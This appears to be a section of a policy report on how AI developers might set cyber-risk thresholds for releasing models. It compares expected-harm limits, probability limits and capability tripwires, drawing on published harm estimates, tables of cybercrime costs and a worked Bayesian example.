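With either design, the limit should be on the absolute increase. Koessler and colleagues point out that 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

A tripwire requires no estimate of harm. Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model can complete every step of a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. No model managed this before 2026. In tests that spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did it in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. Outsiders can run the same test on every company's models, and nobody has to agree first on what NotPetya cost. A shared tripwire would have applied to both models, whereas OpenAI had a cyber threshold and Anthropic didn't.

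The test needs a fixed budget of computing power, which Anterola and colleagues set at 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails within the chosen budget might therefore succeed if an attacker lets it use more tokens.

Their rule also has a statistical flaw. It requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, which is meant to prevent one lucky run from triggering the safeguards. But with the type of interval they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once. One success in ten runs, for example, gives an interval of about 0.3% to 45%. Requiring the lower end to exceed 5% would fix this, because a model would then need at least three successes in ten. GPT-5.5 would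 not have met that threshold.

A tripwire can also be based on how much a model helps attackers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* cites the AI company Magic, whose threshold includes a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-days. An early version of OpenAI's policy suggested a threshold of doubled productivity on important hacking tasks, but OpenAI later dropped it.

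### The harmonised threshold model

Anterola and colleagues also estimate expected harm, to work out how far a developer would have to restrict access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview. Their formula is

added harm = exposure × sum over kinds of attack of (extra attempts × chance of success × harm per success)

Exposure is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's public service, and lower if fewer attackers have access. The estimate for ransomware against large companies assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI and 10% more, or 5,000, with it. Of those extra attempts, 60% succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $12 billion a year. The same calculation covers ten kinds of attack, which the table groups by the attackers' skill.

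| Attackers | Kinds of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Added by AI with public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1, least skilled | Phishing, common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Tier 2 | Business email fraud, ransomware against smaller firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Tier 3 | Ransomware and data theft at large firms | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Tier 4 | Zero-day attacks, attacks through suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
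| Tier 5, top states | Infrastructure disruption, national-scale intrusions | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

To keep the added harm under $1 billion a year, exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of its level under public access. This assumes that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year. The figure would be 7.4% if the yearly cost were $100 billion and 0.7% if it were $1 trillion.

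Anterola and colleagues assume that safety filters would cut exposure to only about half its level under public access. If anyone could download the model, exposure would double. Vetted access would let through 0.1% of the harm from the least skilled attackers but 9% from top states, which can pose as legitimate customers. On these assumptions, vetted access adds about $0.3 billion in harm a year and meets the limit.

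The paper acknowledges that those exposure figures are guesses. It also sets the number of attempts, the success rates and the harm per success so that the ten baseline figures add up to $500 billion. The 60% success rate for skilled criminals comes from Mythos Preview's six successes in ten attempts on the simulated network, which doesn't measure success against real companies. The paper also multiplies estimates for each stage of such an attack, which gives a rate of 8.4%. Using that rate would lower the total from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion.

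The model also assumes that only the extra attempts have the higher success rates, which lowers its estimate of added harm. If existing criminals in the three lower tiers also used AI and reached the same rates, the added harm would be about $164 billion.

The baseline also conflicts with the record of large attacks. It implies about six successful attacks on infrastructure a year at $3 billion each and slightly more than one national-scale intrusion a year at $10 billion, or about seven attacks a year costing at least $1 billion. The record contains six in 17 years. Secret incidents can't plausibly explain a twentyfold gap for attacks this large. The error makes the model a poor guide to catastrophes, though it barely affects the $67.9 billion figure, because AI is assumed to add almost nothing in the top tier.

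### A yearly total or a single attack

Anterola and colleagues compare a yearly total with $1 billion, a figure from California's law that applies to a single incident. They acknowledge that this mismatch makes the figure only a rough reference point.

How large $1 billion of harm looks depends on whether it is compared with total yearly losses or with the losses from single attacks. It would add only 0.2% to yearly losses of $500 billion, but a single attack costing that much has happened about once every three years.

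With public access, the model's estimate of yearly harm is 68 times the limit. But the two kinds of attack that cost more than $1 billion each would produce only about 0.003 extra successes a year, or one every 380 years. A developer who applied a single-incident limit to the same model could conclude that public release was almost harmless.

That second conclusion is also unreliable, because it follows from the assumption that AI barely helps with the largest attacks. The ten categories don't include data-damaging worms, and Halstead and Righetti's survey respondents expected AI to raise the risk of those attacks severalfold.

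Ordinary crime and catastrophes should have separate limits. The limit for crime should be large enough to be meaningful. A limit of $10 billion a year, a 2% rise, would allow exposure of about 15% in this model. The limit for catastrophes should apply to single attacks.

A developer also has to decide whether each model gets its own limit on added risk. If ten models may each add two percentage points to the chance of a $10 billion attack, together they could add almost twenty. The US space industry used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch. Koessler and colleagues report that it replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A combined limit for AI models across companies would need a regulator, since no company controls what its competitors release.

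### How severe an event to choose

An extreme scenario can be a poor basis for a threshold because it may not point to a specific ability that developers can test, as GovAI found for the $100 billion attack on the power grid. A threshold tied to that scenario could also trigger too late, after AI had become more dangerous in other ways. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* adds that focusing on new and extreme attacks can distract developers from gradual improvements in ordinary ones, which may do more to give attackers an advantage over defenders.

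The reason to consider extreme scenarios is that they may account for most of the expected loss. If we use the yearly probabilities estimated from the record and count each attack at the minimum cost for its step on the severity ladder, attacks of $1 billion or more cost an average of about $2.7 billion a year. Attacks of at least $100 billion account for about $1.9 billion of that. A developer that considered only attacks on the scale of those already seen would miss about 70% of the expected loss from large attacks.

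No attack of that size has ever happened, so the 70% is mostly extrapolation. If the two highest probabilities were five times lower, the share would fall to about 30%. That would still be too much to ignore, but the size of the drop shows that the exact figure is unreliable.

The two sides disagree less about worms than they seem to, because the same exploit could be used in a worm that does $10 billion in damage or one that does $100 billion. A threshold set for the smaller worm would therefore also cover the larger one, but this reasoning doesn't apply to attacks on the grid.

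A developer can also set a probability limit for each level of severity instead of choosing a single level. Dutch nuclear regulators do this for deaths, requiring an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely. Koessler and colleagues give the rule as a maximum yearly probability of 10⁻⁵/N² for an accident killing 10 × N people. The yearly limit is therefore one in 100,000 for ten deaths, one in ten million for a hundred, and one in a billion for a thousand.

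If a developer allows the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack to rise by two percentage points, the Dutch rule would allow a rise of 0.02 points for a $100 billion attack, while a simple proportional rule would allow 0.2 points. Both increases are far too small for the evidence to confirm, because the record is consistent with a yearly chance of a $100 billion attack anywhere from near zero to 11%.

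A developer also can't simply copy another industry's risk threshold. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The difference partly reflects how much each activity is worth and how much it would cost to make it safer, and both are disputed for AI.

### How far ahead to count the harm

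Halstead and Righetti argue that a developer setting a capability threshold should count misuse over only about 6 to 12 months, even though the model may remain available for years. When they wrote, freely downloadable models were about six months behind the best ones. Attackers can remove the safeguards from a downloadable model, so once one matches the original model's capabilities, restrictions on the original do little to prevent misuse.

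Their other reason is that training a model of a given ability gets cheaper over time. They cite estimates that better algorithms make training 2 to 6 times more efficient each year, and that hardware provides 1.6 to 2.9 times as much computing per dollar each year. Together, these cut the cost of a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 17 a year. Many rules apply only to models trained with a lot of computing power, so within a year some models as capable as those covered would fall outside the rules.

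This is a good reason not to credit a restriction with preventing ten years of harm, but a weaker reason to ignore everything after six months. The lag behind the best models could grow, and an attacker could develop an exploit within the six months and use it later. Koessler and colleagues warn that if every developer assumes others will soon release something as capable, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

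Twelve months is a better horizon than six because defenders are likely to gain later than attackers, so a six-month horizon would include most of the early harm and almost none of the improvement in security. The limit has to match the horizon. Two percentage points a year is roughly one point per six months, so a developer that cut the horizon from twelve months to six without lowering the limit would allow about twice as much risk per year.

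### The cost of restricting defenders

Anterola and colleagues assume that AI gives defenders no benefit, then test how much this assumption matters. If defensive AI offset half of the harm that AI adds in the two least skilled tiers, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. If it offset all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain, still well above their limit.

But defenders could also use the model to stop attacks that would have happened anyway. If it helped them cut the roughly $400 billion of yearly damage from ordinary cybercrime by 1%, it would prevent $4 billion of damage a year. That is about as much as the adjusted record suggests a freely available exploit-writing model would add through very large attacks. A developer therefore can't treat the benefit as zero, though these estimates are far too rough to show that release would do more good than harm.

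CSIS argues that AI could transform American cyber defence by letting defenders find flaws and respond to attacks at machine speed, but only if government and industry work to spread it. Vetted access keeps some of this benefit, although smaller organisations may struggle to get it. S&P Global reports that a US executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI security tools. Many of these organisations probably lack the staff to apply for special access or to use it well. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a similar problem for whole countries, where firms without access to advanced models would be less able to defend themselves and less productive than competitors with access.

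An expected-harm limit can count these benefits by subtracting the losses that defenders prevent. A limit on the chance of a $10 billion attack counts them only if they make such attacks rarer. A tripwire does not count them, so the developer has to consider them when deciding what to do once a model crosses it. Defenders lose much less if the developer restricts the most dangerous features to vetted users than if it withholds the model.

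### Updating the estimate

These estimates will go out of date as models and attackers change. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a probability and arrows show which variables affect which others. When new evidence changes one probability, the network recalculates the rest.

As an invented example, suppose an analyst gives a 30% chance that a model meets the survey's condition, meaning that it lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop elite exploits. The model then passes a hard exploit-writing test. The analyst thinks a model that meets the condition would pass 90% of the time, and one that doesn't would pass 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model meets the condition rises to

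(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 56%

If the model were freely available, the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack would then rise from about 10% to 13%.

This calculation shows how much one test result should change the estimate, whereas a strict threshold only separates passes from failures. A network can also include connections that Anterola and colleagues leave out, such as stolen passwords making ransomware attacks easier. An analyst can vary each input to find which one affects the result most, then spend the next testing budget on that input.

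The method still requires guesswork. The 90% and 30% in the example are guesses, and a realistic network would need dozens of such numbers. The white paper acknowledges that data are scarce, experts disagree, and the network would need constant maintenance. It also says that society has to decide how much risk is intolerable, because statistics can't determine that.

### One threshold under all three designs

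Consider a developer deciding whether to let anyone download a model that would meet the survey's condition. The developer counts harm over one year.

| Design | Limit | Estimate for unrestricted release | Exposure allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added expected harm | $1 billion a year | $1 billion to $10 billion from the first worm, in Halstead and Righetti's risk model | 10% to 100% |
| Chance of a $10 billion attack | Two more percentage points a year | 10 to 15 more points | 12% to 18% |
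| Tripwire | One elite exploit in a fixed test | None needed | Not specified |

In this table, an exposure of 100% means unrestricted release. The calculation assumes that the added harm falls in proportion to exposure.

Under the expected-harm design, the allowed exposure depends heavily on which estimate of harm the developer uses. The median survey answers imply that AI would add roughly $23 billion to $52 billion a year in harm, which would lower the allowed exposure to between 2% and 4%. The risk model is a better guide than the survey's dollar figures, but even its estimates range from low enough to release the AI model freely to high enough to require blocking 90% of the risk.

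The probability design gives a narrower range, partly because it doesn't require an estimate of how much the largest worms would cost. But much of that precision is false because the historical chance is so uncertain. If that chance is 0.1%, the bottom of its range, even a fourfold increase would stay within the limit, but if it is 28%, the top, the increase would be at least 35 points.

The developer can also follow Koessler and colleagues' advice to turn the probability limit into a capability threshold. If a release that helps 25% of moderately skilled hackers adds 10 to 15 points, and the rate of attacks rises in proportion to the number of hackers helped, then the two-point limit corresponds to helping about 3% to 5% of them. The survey's 25% would be much too high a threshold for a model that anyone can download.

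Testing this directly is hardly practical. If 20 hackers tried and none succeeded, the result would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to 14%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3% would require about 100 hackers to try and all of them to fail. At three months each, that is 25 person-years of skilled work to test one model, whereas OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning.

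The developer therefore still needs a tripwire, but now has a reason for where to put it. It could give the model a set of recently patched flaws in widely used software and a fixed computing budget, and require safeguards if the model writes even one exploit that meets the elite definition. Because experts would run the test, it would probably trigger before moderately skilled hackers could use the model to write such an exploit. Triggering early is an acceptable error if the result is that only vetted defenders can use the model to write exploits, but a much more serious one if the result is a halt to development.

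Of the three designs, the probability limit is the best basis for this threshold because the main danger is a single large attack. The tripwire is the best way to apply that limit. The expected-harm limit suits fraud and ordinary ransomware better, because their harm comes from thousands of small losses.

### Signs of a badly set threshold

A threshold has a problem if models of very different ability get the same result. In the harmonised model, a system that never completes the simulated attack would add $49.9 billion a year in harm with public access, compared with $67.9 billion for Mythos Preview. Both figures are at least about fifty times the $1 billion limit, so the limit can't help a developer tell the two systems apart. A tripwire has the same problem once every new model crosses it. Anterola and colleagues reject the Cybench hacking test because models already solve about 93% of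 it.

A verdict is also suspect if it depends on a number the developer guessed. Vetted access is within the $1 billion limit, with an estimate of $0.3 billion, but it would exceed the limit if cybercrime costs $1 trillion a year and the guessed exposure figures are too low by half. A developer should publish the values at which its decision would change, so that outsiders know which numbers to check.

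A developer that raises its limit after seeing a model's results may have learned something that justifies the change, or may just want to release the model. It would help outsiders tell which if the developer gave a written reason and checked whether the new limit would have changed earlier decisions.

Finally, a threshold should rest on predictions that data could prove wrong. Murray and colleagues note that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly damage stays flat, its makers can find the mistake. This check works for ordinary crime, but a rise from 6% to 20% in the chance of a $10 billion attack could go unnoticed for years. For worms, a developer could instead predict how many elite exploits attackers will use each year. Halstead and Righetti counted about five in 2025. If models that can write such exploits become freely available and the number stays near five,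 the estimate behind the threshold was probably too high.
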